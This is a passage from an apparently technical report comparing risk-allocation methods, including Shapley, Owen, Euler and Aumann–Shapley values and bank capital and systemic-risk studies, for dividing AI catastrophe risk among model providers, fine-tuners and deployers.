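A fine-tuner adds risk only if it arrives after B and before every other copy. With a thousand copies, at least one almost always arrives before B, so the fine-tuners' joint share falls almost to zero. About four fifths of what they lose goes to B and the rest to D. A single fine-tuner could cut its total share from 0.333 to 0.2 by publishing its model twice under different names.

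The Owen value removes this incentive if the analyst puts all the copies in one group. B then has 0.633 points, the fine-tuners together have 0.333 and D has 0.233, however many copies there are. With a thousand copies, each fine-tuner receives about 0.0003 points. Grouping also reduces the computation. Faigle and Kern proved that computing a Shapley value exactly takes exponentially many steps in general, but three groups have only eight coalitions. *The permission-Owen value* (Abe, Lowing and colleagues, 2025) combines grouping with vetoes in a rule designed for cases in which groups of people cause harm through a series of wrongful acts. A regulator could use this rule to treat all fine-tuners as one group that needs the provider's permission.

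Duplicates have a different effect again when B is put first. B's share stays at 0.2. As the number of copies grows, the fine-tuners' joint share falls from 0.6 towards 0.4 and D's rises from 0.4 towards 0.6, because D more often arrives after a dangerous version exists.

The shares differ when each fine-tune adds a separate risk. Suppose B alone creates 0.2 points of risk and each of a thousand fine-tunes adds 0.001, with no deployer involved. The total is again 1.2. The plain Shapley value splits each added risk equally between its fine-tuner and B, so B receives 0.7 points and each fine-tuner 0.0005. Gilles and colleagues find the same equal split whenever an actor needs permission from one other actor. Grouping the fine-tuners makes no difference here. If another thousand such fine-tunes appear, the total rises to 2.2 and B's share rises to 1.2. Under the precedence rule, B's share stays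 at 0.2.

So in both cases the provider's plain Shapley share grows as its model becomes more popular. That is reasonable if B chose to let anyone adapt the model and could have foreseen what they would do, but it is harder to defend if the fine-tuners stole the model.

Real fine-tunes fall between these two cases. Two versions may share most but not all of their dangerous skills, so the analyst has to judge how similar they must be to belong in one group. If the analyst groups too few of the copies, the duplication increases the provider's share.

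Harmless fine-tunes can distort the shares assigned under the precedence rule. Suppose a catastrophe requires a base model and a hacking tool from an unrelated company, and either can come first. Each company is assigned half the risk. Now a thousand businesses adapt the base model for bookkeeping. They add no risk, but each must arrive after the base-model provider, so only the toolmaker can arrive before it. The provider arrives after the toolmaker in only one of every 1,002 possible orders, and its share falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

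Algaba and van den Brink demonstrate this defect with a growing line of irrelevant actors, each of whom depends on the one before. They also describe a repair, the *hierarchical solution*, which Algaba and others published in 2017. It divides each interaction term based only on the actors who produce it and the orders in which they can arrive. The bookkeeping businesses then have no effect, and the provider and the toolmaker again have half the risk each.

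## Euler allocation and its extension to risks that do not scale

The Shapley-based rules treat every actor as either present or absent. Banks more often have to decide whether to make a business slightly larger or smaller, and Euler allocation is designed for that decision. It assumes that risk grows in proportion to activity, which is reasonable for trading losses but a poor assumption for an AI catastrophe.

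### Dividing a bank's capital

A bank holds equity capital, money from its owners, to absorb losses. Its trading desk and its mortgage business are unlikely to have their worst years together, so they can share capital and need less than two separate firms would. But to judge whether the mortgage business earns enough, a manager must first know how much of the shared capital it uses.

*Banks' internal capital markets* (Bajaj, Binmore and colleagues, 2018) describes a review of a sample of banks by Bank of England supervisors. Banks use allocated capital to compare business lines, set prices and choose strategy. Most start from risk-weighted assets, which are loans and other exposures weighted by how risky regulators consider them, but practices vary widely. Some banks allocate capital by each line's contribution to losses in a severe stress scenario, which could give the lines a stronger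 reason to reduce those losses.

### The Euler contribution

Let u_i be the activity of unit i, and let R(u) be the total risk when the units have activities u. The *Euler contribution* of unit i is

E_i = u_i × ∂R/∂u_i

The partial derivative ∂R/∂u_i is the rate at which total risk rises when unit i grows and the others stay the same. Multiplying it by the unit's size, u_i, gives the unit's contribution to the total risk. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) explains that, by Euler's theorem, these contributions sum to the total risk at every level of activity if and only if the risk measure is homogeneous of degree one, so that, for example, doubling every activity doubles the risk.

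If all the activities grow by 1%, the total risk rises by about 1% of the sum of the Euler contributions. If the measure is homogeneous of degree one, the total risk also rises by exactly 1%, so the contributions sum to the total. If doubling every activity instead multiplies the risk by 2^k, the contributions sum to k times the total. For example, the variance of a bank's profits quadruples when every position doubles, so the positions' contributions sum to twice the variance.

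Suppose a bank has two units whose profits are independent, with standard deviations of $3 million and $4 million. (The standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from their average.) For independent units the squares add, so the total is √(9 + 16) = 5. With variable activities it is

R(u) = √(9u₁² + 16u₂²)

At the present size, where both activities equal 1, the derivatives are 9/5 and 16/5. The table compares these Euler contributions with the results of other methods.

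| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone risk | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Last-in marginal contribution | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Last-in contribution, rescaled | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Euler contribution | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |

A unit's Euler contribution to the standard deviation is the covariance of its profit with the bank's total profit, divided by the total standard deviation. If the two units' profits moved perfectly together, the total standard deviation would be 7 and the contributions 3 and 4. If the correlation were −0.9, the total standard deviation would be 1.84 and unit 1 would contribute −0.98, because its profits would tend to offset unit 2's losses.

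Tasche proves that the Euler contribution is at least as large as the last-in contribution and no larger than the stand-alone risk if the risk measure is smooth, is homogeneous of degree one and never puts the combined risk above the sum of the stand-alone risks.

### Which unit to expand

Tasche measures a unit's return by dividing its expected profit by its share of the risk. If that return is higher than the bank's overall return, expanding the unit slightly should raise the overall return. He proves that when total risk changes smoothly with activity, only the Euler contributions guarantee this for every possible set of profits.

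Suppose the bank in the example expects a profit of $10 million, of which unit 1 earns $3.8 million. The bank earns 10/5 = $2 per dollar of risk. Unit 1 earns 3.8/1.8 = $2.11 per dollar on its Euler share, which suggests expanding it, but only 3.8/2 = $1.90 on its Shapley share, which suggests shrinking it. If the bank expands unit 1 by 10%, profit rises to $10.38 million and risk to $5.186 million, so the bank's return rises slightly, to $2.002, as the Euler share indicated.

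This is because growing unit 1 by 1% adds 1% of its profit to the bank's profit and about 1% of its Euler contribution to the bank's risk. The bank's return on risk therefore rises only if unit 1's ratio of profit to Euler contribution is above the bank's overall ratio of profit to risk. Replacing the Euler contribution with any other share gives the wrong answer, for some profits, about whether growth raises the return. With the bank's profit fixed at $10 million, the Shapley share is wrong when unit 1 earns between $3.6 million and $4 million, and the rescaled last-in share is wrong when it earns between $3.33 million and $3.6 million.

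The signal applies only to small changes. In the example, the bank should stop expanding unit 1 once it has grown by about 9%, because both units then earn the same return on their Euler shares. A bank deciding whether to close a unit needs the unit's last-in contribution instead.

The growth also has to increase every possible loss by the same proportion. *Marginal Decomposition of Risk Measures* (Venter, Major and Kreps, 2006) distinguishes scaling a unit in this way from adding new business. An insurer can scale a unit by passing a smaller percentage of every policy to a reinsurer. More often, an insurer grows by selling new policies, and low losses on some can offset high losses on others. If all the policies are independent and similar, doubling their number multiplies the standard deviation by only 1.41. If growth were measured by the number of policies, the Euler contributions in the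 example would be 0.9 and 1.6, which sum to half the total.

De Angelis and Granito (2015), in *Capital allocation and risk appetite under Solvency II framework*, applied Euler's rule to the standard capital formula for insurers in the European Union. The formula combines separate risks much as the example combines standard deviations, but with correlations set by the regulator. They illustrate this with an insurer that has eleven lines of business and an overall expected return of 9.5%. Medical expenses insurance took 5% of the allocated capital and had an expected return of 14.7%, while income protection took 13% and had an expected return of −0.9%. By Tasche's result, the insurer could raise its overall return by slightly expanding medical expenses insurance or shrinking income protection.

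### Average losses in the worst cases

The standard deviation treats unusually good years as risk too. Expected shortfall counts only the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years, and is also homogeneous of degree one. A unit's Euler contribution to it is the unit's own average loss in the cases where the *total* loss is extreme:

E_i = average of L_i over the cases in which L is among the worst 1%

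Here L_i is the unit's loss and L is the bank's. Suppose a bank simulates 1,000 years and loses an average of $50 million in the worst ten. If unit 1 loses an average of $15 million in those ten years and unit 2 loses $35 million, those are their contributions. They add up to $50 million because the units' losses add up to the bank's loss in every year. Tarashev and colleagues' version with fixed worst cases gives the same figures.

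If profits are normally distributed with mean zero, expected shortfall for the worst 1% is about 2.67 times the standard deviation. The total in the two-unit example is then 13.3, and the contributions are 4.8 and 8.5, in the same proportions as before.

The contributions are easy to calculate from a simulation, but they depend on only ten of the 1,000 years, and Tasche cites Yamai and Yoshiba's finding that such estimates are very volatile. Venter and colleagues show that a tail measure scales if its cutoff is a percentile, such as the worst 1%, but not if it is a fixed sum, such as $40 million. With a fixed cutoff, the units' average losses still add up to the total, but they no longer show how the risk would change if a unit grew.

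### What an AI company's activity would be

When a trading desk doubles all its positions, it doubles every gain and loss. No obvious measure of an AI company's activity works this way. Doubling the number of users brings in new people, each with a separate chance of misusing the model, so it resembles selling new insurance policies. Doubling the number of queries may add little risk if a malicious user could already ask as many as they needed. More training compute changes what the model can do, and the risk may stay near zero over a wide range of compute and then rise steeply. Copies of one model share its flaws, so running a second copy may barely change the chance that the model is dangerous but could make the consequences worse.

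A probability of catastrophe is not homogeneous under any of these measures, because it cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a single developer creates a 60% risk through many small, independent chances of disaster. Doubling the number of chances raises the risk to 84%, not 120%. Euler allocation attributes only 36.7 percentage points to the developer, although it created all 60.

The error is small when the total risk is small and the chances are independent. For ten developers with a 1% risk each, the Euler contributions sum to 9.09 percentage points, close to the total of 9.56%. In a supply chain, the problem remains even when the probabilities are small. If part of the risk is proportional to the activity of each of three companies, doubling all three activities multiplies that part by eight.

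Measuring deaths instead of probabilities has another limit: a catastrophe can kill at most everyone alive, or roughly 8 billion people. Suppose that in one scenario a first developer's systems alone would kill 6 billion people, a second developer's alone would kill 4 billion, and the deaths add up until nobody is left. Together the systems kill 8 billion. A slight change in either developer's activity would not change that total, so both Euler contributions are zero. Tasche shows that a capped loss can still scale if the cap grows in proportion to activity, as it can in some credit products, but the human population does not grow with the AI industry.

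Activity can also mean the probability that an actor takes part at all. Guillermo Owen used this idea to extend a table of coalition risks to every level of participation between 0 and 1, as *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The extended function is the average coalition risk when each actor independently takes part with its own probability. If b, f and d are the probabilities for the three companies in Example 2, it is

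R(b, f, d) = 0.2b + 0.4bf + 0.2bd + 0.4bfd

The coefficients are the interaction terms from the earlier sections. When all three companies are certain to take part, the derivatives are 1.2 for B, 0.8 for F and 0.6 for D, which sum to 2.6 instead of 1.2. These derivatives equal the last-in contributions exactly because the risk is linear in each company's probability of taking part, so the slope is the difference in risk between the company's presence and absence.

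### Adding up the risk from zero

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1974 that repairs the sum. The *Aumann–Shapley value* of actor i is

A_i = u_i × ∫₀¹ ∂R/∂u_i(tu) dt

The analyst imagines all the activities growing in fixed proportions from zero to their present levels, where t is the fraction of those levels reached so far. At every stage, each actor's share grows by the risk that its own growth adds. The shares therefore sum to R(u) − R(0), the total risk above the baseline, whether or not the risk is homogeneous. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers use the same formula, called integrated gradients, to explain which inputs produced a model's output.

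In the extinction example, deaths reach 8 billion when t is 0.8, and further growth adds no more deaths. The first developer's share is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 billion and the second's is 3.2 billion. The Shapley value gives them 5 billion and 3 billion.

The Aumann–Shapley rule also corrects attributions that sum to more than the total change. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe a firm that buys parts abroad. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the foreign price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the cost rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope of the cost at the new values attributes 18 to the quantity, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These sum to 130.5, although the cost rose by only 86. Applying the Aumann–Shapley formula from the old values to the new ones gives 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to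 86.

For Example 2, the rates at which the companies add risk at stage t are:

- B: 0.2 + 0.6t + 0.4t²
- F: 0.4t + 0.4t²
- D: 0.2t + 0.4t²

Averaging these rates from t = 0 to t = 1 gives 0.633, 0.333 and 0.233, the ordinary Shapley values. Averaging divides any part of the risk that needs two companies by two, and any part that needs three companies by three, which removes the repeated counting in the last-in contributions. In Example 1, a developer's rate falls from 72 points at t = 0 to 2.88 at t = 1 and averages 29.76, which is again the Shapley value.

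This works for every table of coalition risks if an actor's activity is defined as its probability of taking part. The rate at stage t is then the average risk an actor adds when each of the others takes part with probability t. Owen proved that the average of this rate over all values of t is the actor's Shapley value.

The Aumann–Shapley and Shapley values differ in the bank example. Standard deviation is homogeneous of degree one, so the slopes stay the same as all activities grow together, and the Aumann–Shapley value equals the Euler contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. The Shapley value, which averages over adding the actors one at a time in random order, is 2 and 3. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two values are guaranteed to agree only for functions in which no actor's activity appears to more than the first power in any term it shares with others.

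If the analyst cuts each actor into smaller and smaller slices and adds the slices in random order, the Shapley value approaches the Aumann–Shapley value. Cutting each bank unit in half lowers unit 1's Shapley share from 2 to 1.94, and finer slices bring it towards its Aumann–Shapley share of 1.8.

*Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations* (Overbeck and Schindler, 2021) extends the approach to a financial system of separate firms. One firm's profits do not normally cover another's losses, so the system's loss is not the sum of the firms' results. The paper's rule still allocates all of the system's risk if the risk measure is differentiable. Rival AI developers are more like this system of firms than like a single bank.

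Aumann–Shapley shares add up to the total risk, but they can give the wrong signal about which activities to expand. Tasche shows that a smooth risk measure allows both full allocation and the right signal only if it is homogeneous of degree one. Suppose the companies in Example 2 produce benefits worth 12 in total, including 9 from B, and each company's benefits are proportional to its own activity. The chain then produces benefits of 10 per percentage point of risk, while B produces 14.2 per point of its Aumann–Shapley share, which suggests expanding B. But if B cut its activity by 10%, the benefits would fall to 11.1 and the risk to 1.08%, so the benefits per point would rise to 10.3. A regulator therefore needs B's Aumann–Shapley share of 0.633 points to divide a fixed total, but B's marginal contribution of 1.2 points to decide whether B should grow.

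### How the choice of activity changes the shares

Sun and Sundararajan show that a change of unit does not affect the Aumann–Shapley value, so an analyst gets the same result whether users are counted in thousands or in millions. The result can change, however, if the analyst replaces one kind of activity with another.

If the analyst measures B's activity by its training compute, each term in the formula for Example 2 depends on how dangerous B would be with less compute. In the table, only that relationship changes, and every coalition risk stays the same.

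| B's part in the risk with half its present compute | B | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large (proportional) | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| A quarter as large (square) | 0.800 | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| 71% as large (square root) | 0.480 | 0.427 | 0.293 |

B's share ranges from 0.48 to 0.80 points, although all three rows describe the same companies with the same present risk. If danger grows with the square of compute, most of B's danger appears late, when F and D are already active, so B gets more of the risk they produce together. The analyst therefore needs to estimate the danger from B at every smaller scale, as well as the seven coalition risks.

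The shares also depend on the assumption that all activities grow together. *RiskTrace* (Sui and Tang, 2026) uses the simplest case, a risk equal to the product of two activities. Growing both together gives each actor half the risk, while growing one fully before the other gives all of it to the actor whose activity grows second. In Example 2, growing B first, then F and then D gives shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the same as the precedence rule with a fixed order. Growing the activities together treats them as simultaneous, but activities in a supply chain are not.

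### Kinks, fixed amounts and jumps

Both rules depend on slopes, but total risk can have a sharp corner or a jump where no single slope exists. Capital rules for banks and insurers contain many such corners and jumps. Sui and Tang illustrate three of them with two trades, each of size 1.

| Rule for total capital | Capital | Euler contributions | Aumann–Shapley value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
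| Kink: the larger of the two trades | 1 | Any split that sums to 1 | ½ and ½, by convention | ½ and ½ |
| Fixed amount: the larger of 2 + w₁ + w₂ and 1 + 3w₁ + 2w₂ | 6 | 3 and 2 | 2.33 and 1.67 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| Jump: w₁ + w₂, plus a further w₁ once trade 1 is at least as large as trade 2 | 3 | None | None | 2 and 1 |

At the kink, enlarging either trade raises the capital, but shrinking either one alone leaves it unchanged. *Suitability of Capital Allocations for Performance Measurement* (Kromer and Overbeck, 2013) shows that under a slightly weaker version of Tasche's test, suitable shares usually still exist at such points but are no longer unique.

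Two AI developers with equal and perfectly correlated risks are at a kink. Unequal developers avoid the kink, but their shares can still change abruptly when risk estimates change. In the earlier airport-runway example, with correlated risks of 1%, 2% and 4%, the Shapley value gave all three developers a share. If activity scales each developer's own risk, the Euler and Aumann–Shapley rules both assign all four percentage points to the most dangerous developer. If a new estimate put the second developer's risk at 4.1%, both rules would assign all the risk to that developer instead.

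In the second row of the table, capital is 2 with no trades, and the trades raise it to 6. The Euler contributions sum to 5, which matches neither the total of 6 nor the 4 that the trades add. The other two rules correctly divide the 4 and leave the baseline of 2 unassigned.

Past activity can also act as a fixed amount. In another of Sui and Tang's examples, capital is the larger of today's position and 1.5 times the average of today's position and an earlier one. If the earlier position was 3 and today's is 1, capital is 3. Today's position contributes only 0.75, so closing it would still leave 2.25. An AI developer that has published a model for anyone to download is in a similar situation, because ending new releases does not remove the copies people already have.

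Sui and Tang analysed eleven sets of rules for bank capital, trading collateral and insurance. The Euler contributions add up correctly for three of them, for a fourth under restrictions, and not for the other seven. The Aumann–Shapley value fails for only one set, though it needs restrictions for four others. The Shapley value never fails outright, because it doesn't need slopes. It only needs a defined risk for every coalition, which three sets of rules guarantee only under restrictions. These results apply to mathematical models of the rules, which omit some details of the actual rules. One of the seven Euler failures is the EU insurance formula, which includes adjustments for taxes and for policyholder benefits that can absorb losses. These adjustments contain fixed amounts, and De Angelis and Granito avoided the problem by leaving these adjustments out.

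Jumps in risk are the most serious problem for AI, where a catastrophe may happen only once a threshold is reached. In an earlier example, six companies supplied criminals with 100 units of computing capacity, and defences failed at 51. As the companies' supplies grow together, the risk is flat before and after a jump at 51 units. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so adding up the slopes assigns none of the risk to any company.

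An analyst could replace the jump with a smooth curve. Sui and Tang advise against silently smoothing a regulation in this way, because the smoothed version is a different rule. The objection is weaker for AI, where nobody knows the exact threshold. If the threshold could plausibly lie anywhere in a wide range, the estimated probability of catastrophe already rises gradually with total capacity. The Aumann–Shapley value then divides the risk in proportion to the capacity each company supplies. A company that supplies one of the 100 units is assigned 1% of the risk, whereas the Shapley value with a known threshold assigned it 10% or nothing.

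## Why the methods disagree and how far apart they land

The methods disagree because some of the risk exists only when several actors are active together, and each method divides that part differently. Interaction terms isolate that part. The term for a pair is the pair's coalition risk minus the two stand-alone risks, and the term for three actors is their total risk minus the three pair terms and the three stand-alone risks.

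In Example 2, B creates 0.2 points of risk alone and another 1.0 point jointly, made up of the terms it shares with F (0.4), with D (0.2) and with both (0.4). Stand-alone risk leaves out the shared terms. Last-in contributions count each shared term in full for every member, the Shapley value splits it equally among them, and the precedence rule assigns all of it to whichever member arrives last. B's share therefore ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 points.

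In Example 1, the terms are 72 points for each developer, −57.6 for each pair and 46.08 for all three. The negative pair terms correct for double counting. Each pair of developers succeeds together 64% of the time, and 90% of those cases end in catastrophe, so their two stand-alone risks count the same 57.6 points twice. Subtracting this overlap for all three pairs removes too much when all three developers succeed, so the last term adds 46.08 points back.

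Each method makes these corrections a different number of times:

- Stand-alone risks make none, so they sum to 3 × 72 = 216.
- Shapley values make each correction once, so they sum to 216 − 172.8 + 46.08 = 89.28.
- Last-in contributions make each correction once for every member of the group, so they sum to 216 − 2 × 172.8 + 3 × 46.08 = 8.64.

This is why stand-alone risk gives the highest figures for substitutes and the lowest for complements, while the last-in contribution does the reverse.

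The table also includes the *Banzhaf index*, which John Banzhaf proposed for measuring voting power. It averages the risk an actor adds to every possible coalition of the others, weighting each coalition equally, whereas the Shapley value weights each coalition *size* equally.

| Method | What happens to a term shared by k actors | Example 1, each developer | Sum | Example 2, B | F | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
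| Stand-alone risk | Nobody receives it | 72 | 216 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Last-in marginal contribution | Every member receives all of it | 2.88 | 8.64 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Last-in contribution, rescaled | The same, then scaled to fit the total | 29.76 | 89.28 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value | Every member receives 1/k | 29.76 | 89.28 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| Banzhaf index | Every member receives 1/2^(k−1) | 25.92 | 77.76 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
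| Fixed order (B, F, D in Example 2) | The last member to arrive receives all of it | 72, 14.4 and 2.88 | 89.28 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B first, F and D in either order | The same, averaged over two orders | – | – | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| F needs B's permission, D needs both | The members split it with everyone whose permission they need | – | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If activity means an actor's probability of taking part, the Euler contributions equal the last-in contributions and the Aumann–Shapley values equal the Shapley values, so they need no separate rows in the table. With other measures of activity, the interaction terms are not enough to calculate the Euler contributions or the Aumann–Shapley values.

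In Example 1, all the rules that allocate the whole risk and treat identical developers alike give each developer a third, so their results don't differ. They differ in Example 2 because its companies do different things. There, the rules that allocate the whole risk give B anywhere from a sixth to just over half of it.

### When the methods agree

If every shared term is zero, the risks add up. An actor then adds the same amount whether it arrives first, last or in between, so every method in the table except the permission rule gives it its stand-alone risk. The permission rule can still assign an actor part of a risk that someone else creates alone. Euler contributions also equal the stand-alone risks if each actor's risk is proportional to its activity.

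The methods nearly agree when the risks are small and independent. If n developers each have a risk p, the last-in contribution is lower than the stand-alone risk by a fraction 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1), or roughly (n − 1) × p when p is small. For ten developers, the gap is 0.9% if each has a risk of 0.1%, and 8.6% if each has a risk of 1%. At 10% each, the gap is 61%, so the choice of method matters a great deal.

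In a supply chain, the methods disagree even when the risks are small. If every figure in Example 2 were a thousand times smaller, B's stand-alone risk would still be a sixth of the total, and its last-in contribution would still be all of it.

### Twenty banks and the loans between them

The clearest comparison on real data comes from banking. In *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, Drehmann and Tarashev (2011) used two methods to divide expected shortfall among 20 large international banks. Expected shortfall here is the average loss to the banks' outside creditors, such as depositors, in the worst 1% of cases. Drehmann and Tarashev simulated a million sets of shocks, using balance sheets from the end of 2009 and commercial estimates of each bank's chance of default. In the simulation, a bank that fails can bring down the banks that lent to it.

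Their first method, *participation*, assigns each bank the average loss of its own outside creditors in those worst cases. This is the Euler contribution to expected shortfall. Their second method, *contribution*, is a Shapley value. To compute it, they removed banks from the system and recalculated the losses for each of the more than a million possible subgroups.

Moving from participation to contribution lowers the lender's share and raises the borrower's. Suppose bank X lends to bank Y, Y fails, and X can then no longer repay its depositors. The depositors' loss appears at X, so participation assigns all of it to X. But the loss depends on both banks, so contribution treats it as a shared term, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

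Drehmann and Tarashev first showed this in a hypothetical system of nine equally large banks. When four of the banks lend to a central one, the expected shortfall rises from 4.01% to 4.95% of the banks' total debt to outsiders. The central bank is the only one whose failure can spread, yet participation assigns it 0.64 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.66 it assigns each lender. Contribution assigns the central bank 0.90 and each lender 0.56. Splitting the extra 0.94 points equally between the central bank and the four lenders as a group would raise the central bank's share by 0.47, close to the 0.45 rise under contribution.

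If the central bank instead lends to the four others, the result reverses, and its share is higher by participation (1.63 points) than by contribution (1.06). The most extreme case is a central bank that only passes loans from four banks to four others. It has no outside creditors who could lose money, so its participation is zero, but its contribution is 0.22 points because it connects banks that would otherwise be separate.

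The same pattern appears among the 20 real banks. Bank E, an important borrower from other banks, has a share of 0.20 points by participation and 0.27 by contribution. Bank R, which is heavily exposed as a lender, has 0.19 by participation and 0.13 by contribution. The published shares imply that switching methods moves about 8% of the total risk from some banks to others. Without loans between the banks, switching would move only about 4%.

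These results depend on which banks lent to which, and nobody outside the banks had that data. Balance sheets showed only how much each bank had lent to other banks in total. Drehmann and Tarashev therefore constructed two possible networks, one with each bank's loans spread as evenly as possible and one with the loans concentrated among fewer partners. The total risk was nearly the same in both, at 4.3% and 4.4%. Bank K's contribution rose from 0.15 points in the first network to 0.25 in the second, where the choice of method changed its share by only 0.01. Across all the banks, switching networks moved about 5% of the risk, somewhat less than switching methods did.

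They also tested a shortcut that other researchers had used for five Canadian banks. It redefines the worst cases for each subgroup, as contribution does, but keeps each bank's losses as they would be with the whole system in place. For a central bank that both borrows and lends, the shortcut gives 1.56 points, participation gives 1.78, and contribution gives 2.06. Across the invented networks, the shortcut's results were generally closer to those of participation. The results therefore depended most on whether the analyst recalculated the remaining banks' losses after removing one of them.

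A regulator of AI would face the same choice. It could assign each catastrophe to the company whose product the attacker used, which is easy to record and resembles participation. If each term in Example 2 is a separate kind of catastrophe, B would receive 0.2 points for misuse of its original model, F 0.4 for misuse of the specialised version, and D 0.6 for everything that happens through its application. These are the shares from the fixed order B, F, D. The base-model provider is in the borrower's position, because its flaws cause harm that is assigned to other companies.

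### The score that bank supervisors chose

Bank supervisors adopted a score instead of either kind of share. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for them, introduced it in 2011 to decide which global banks must hold extra capital. The score gives equal weight to five categories: size, connections to other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. Each category has one or more indicators, and a bank's result on an indicator is its percentage of the total for a large sample of banks.

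The committee argued that this approach covers many aspects of a bank's importance, is relatively simple, and is more robust than the models then available. It thought those models were at an early stage and might miss some of the ways a bank matters. Drehmann and Tarashev's results partly support the concern about robustness, since Bank K's share rose by two thirds when they changed an assumption that nobody could check.

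The score also leaves out how likely a bank is to fail, because the committee wanted to measure only how much damage the failure would do. In the 20-bank study, the probability of failure was the main influence on the shares when there were no loans between the banks. The largest bank ranked only fourteenth by Shapley value because it was unlikely to fail. A high score therefore does not mean that a bank accounts for a large share of the risk.

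The methods also treat size differently. Tarashev and colleagues proved that if two banks differ only in size, the larger bank's share of expected shortfall is more than proportionally larger. They concluded that penalties should rise faster than size. A bank's score on a size indicator, by contrast, rises only in proportion to its size.

Simple indicators can still come close to a model's results if they measure the right thing. Drehmann and Tarashev took the extra risk created by loans between banks, assigned half to borrowers and half to lenders, and divided each half in proportion to the amounts borrowed or lent. This estimate explained 78% of the variation in how much the banks' Shapley values changed when evenly spread loans were added. It needs only the total risk with and without the loans and two figures from each bank's balance sheet. But Drehmann and Tarashev could check it only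 because they had already calculated the Shapley values.

### Trading desks under bank capital rules

*Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (Scaringi and Bianchetti, 2025) compared methods within a single bank. Its main risk measure was *value at risk*, here the loss a portfolio exceeds 1% of the time.

One test used five units with equally variable profits. Four tended to gain and lose together (correlations of 30%), and the fifth tended to move against each of them (correlations of −30%). The fifth unit is a *hedge*, meaning its gains partly offset the others' losses. The table shows each unit's share of total risk. The Euler and last-in figures follow from the correlations.

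| Method | The hedge | Each of the other four | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to stand-alone risk | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 5% | 24% | 100% |
| Euler contribution | −3% | 26% | 100% |
| Last-in marginal contribution | −11% | 20% | 68% |

The proportional method ignores correlation, so it gives the hedge as large a share as the others. The hedge's Shapley value is lower but still positive because the hedge adds a lot of risk when it comes first in the ordering, as the careful developer does in the variation on Example 1. The hedge's Euler and last-in contributions are negative because they are measured from the whole portfolio, where adding a little more of the hedge lowers the risk and removing it raises the risk.

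Scaringi and Bianchetti then divided the risk of a realistic trading book with hundreds of thousands of financial instruments. They used the Basel 2.5 capital rules, which add value at risk in recent conditions to value at risk in a past period of stress. The book had three levels, with 4, 12 and 24 units. At the top level, the unit with the largest stand-alone risk also had the largest proportional share. Its Shapley value was lower because it hedged the other large units in stressed conditions, and its last-in contribution was negligible.

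At that level, the Shapley values depended mostly on what each unit added when it arrived first (its stand-alone risk) and when it arrived last (its last-in contribution). The formula gives each of these two figures a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of units. When there are more than two units, this is more than the weight on what a unit adds to any other single coalition. When there are only two, the Shapley value is the average of the two figures.

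For 24 units, the exact Shapley calculation would require evaluating more than eight million coalitions per unit, so Scaringi and Bianchetti sampled 5,000 orders and their reverses instead. This made the sampling error too small to see on a chart. Euler allocation was harder to estimate because its formula for value at risk depends on the units' losses at one exact total loss, which a simulation almost never hits. They used two approximations, but on the realistic book both gave results far from the other methods and, in their judgment, far from true Euler contributions. The study therefore does not show how far true Euler and Shapley shares differ on a real trading book.

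They also applied the Shapley value to part of the newer rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. There they compared it only with the proportional method, on the risk from stock prices. The Shapley value reduced the largest shares of risk and increased those of the other desks.

Scaringi and Bianchetti conclude that the Shapley value is the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties, representation of risk and the computation required. This is reasonable for reporting who accounts for the bank's risk. They did not test whether the bank can use the shares to identify which desks to expand, the property Tasche proved for Euler contributions.

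Their treatment of negative shares is also hard to justify for AI. They propose either setting negative shares to zero or removing the minus sign, then rescaling all the shares to fit the total, because banks often want every share to be positive. Removing the minus sign treats a unit that lowers the risk as if it raised it, so an AI developer with a negative share would be assigned a larger share of the risk the more it improved everyone's safety.

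### Blame in simulated teams

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared five rules for dividing blame among the members of a team that performs badly. The total to divide is the difference between the team's score and the best score it could have achieved. The rules include the last-in contribution, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and *max-efficient rationality*, which assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group of members for more than that group could have corrected by itself.

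They designed the fifth rule, *average participation*, themselves. For every possible group, it takes the improvement the group could have made and divides it equally among the members who matter to the outcome, then averages over all the groups.

In one simulation, four agents repeatedly chose between an upper and a lower path, and all four always took the upper one. At each step, the team gained a point if enough agents took the lower path and lost a point otherwise. The researchers varied the number required from one to four. The table shows the total blame each rule assigns, calculated from its formula, as a multiple of the loss to be explained.

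| Agents who must switch | Last-in contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 1 |

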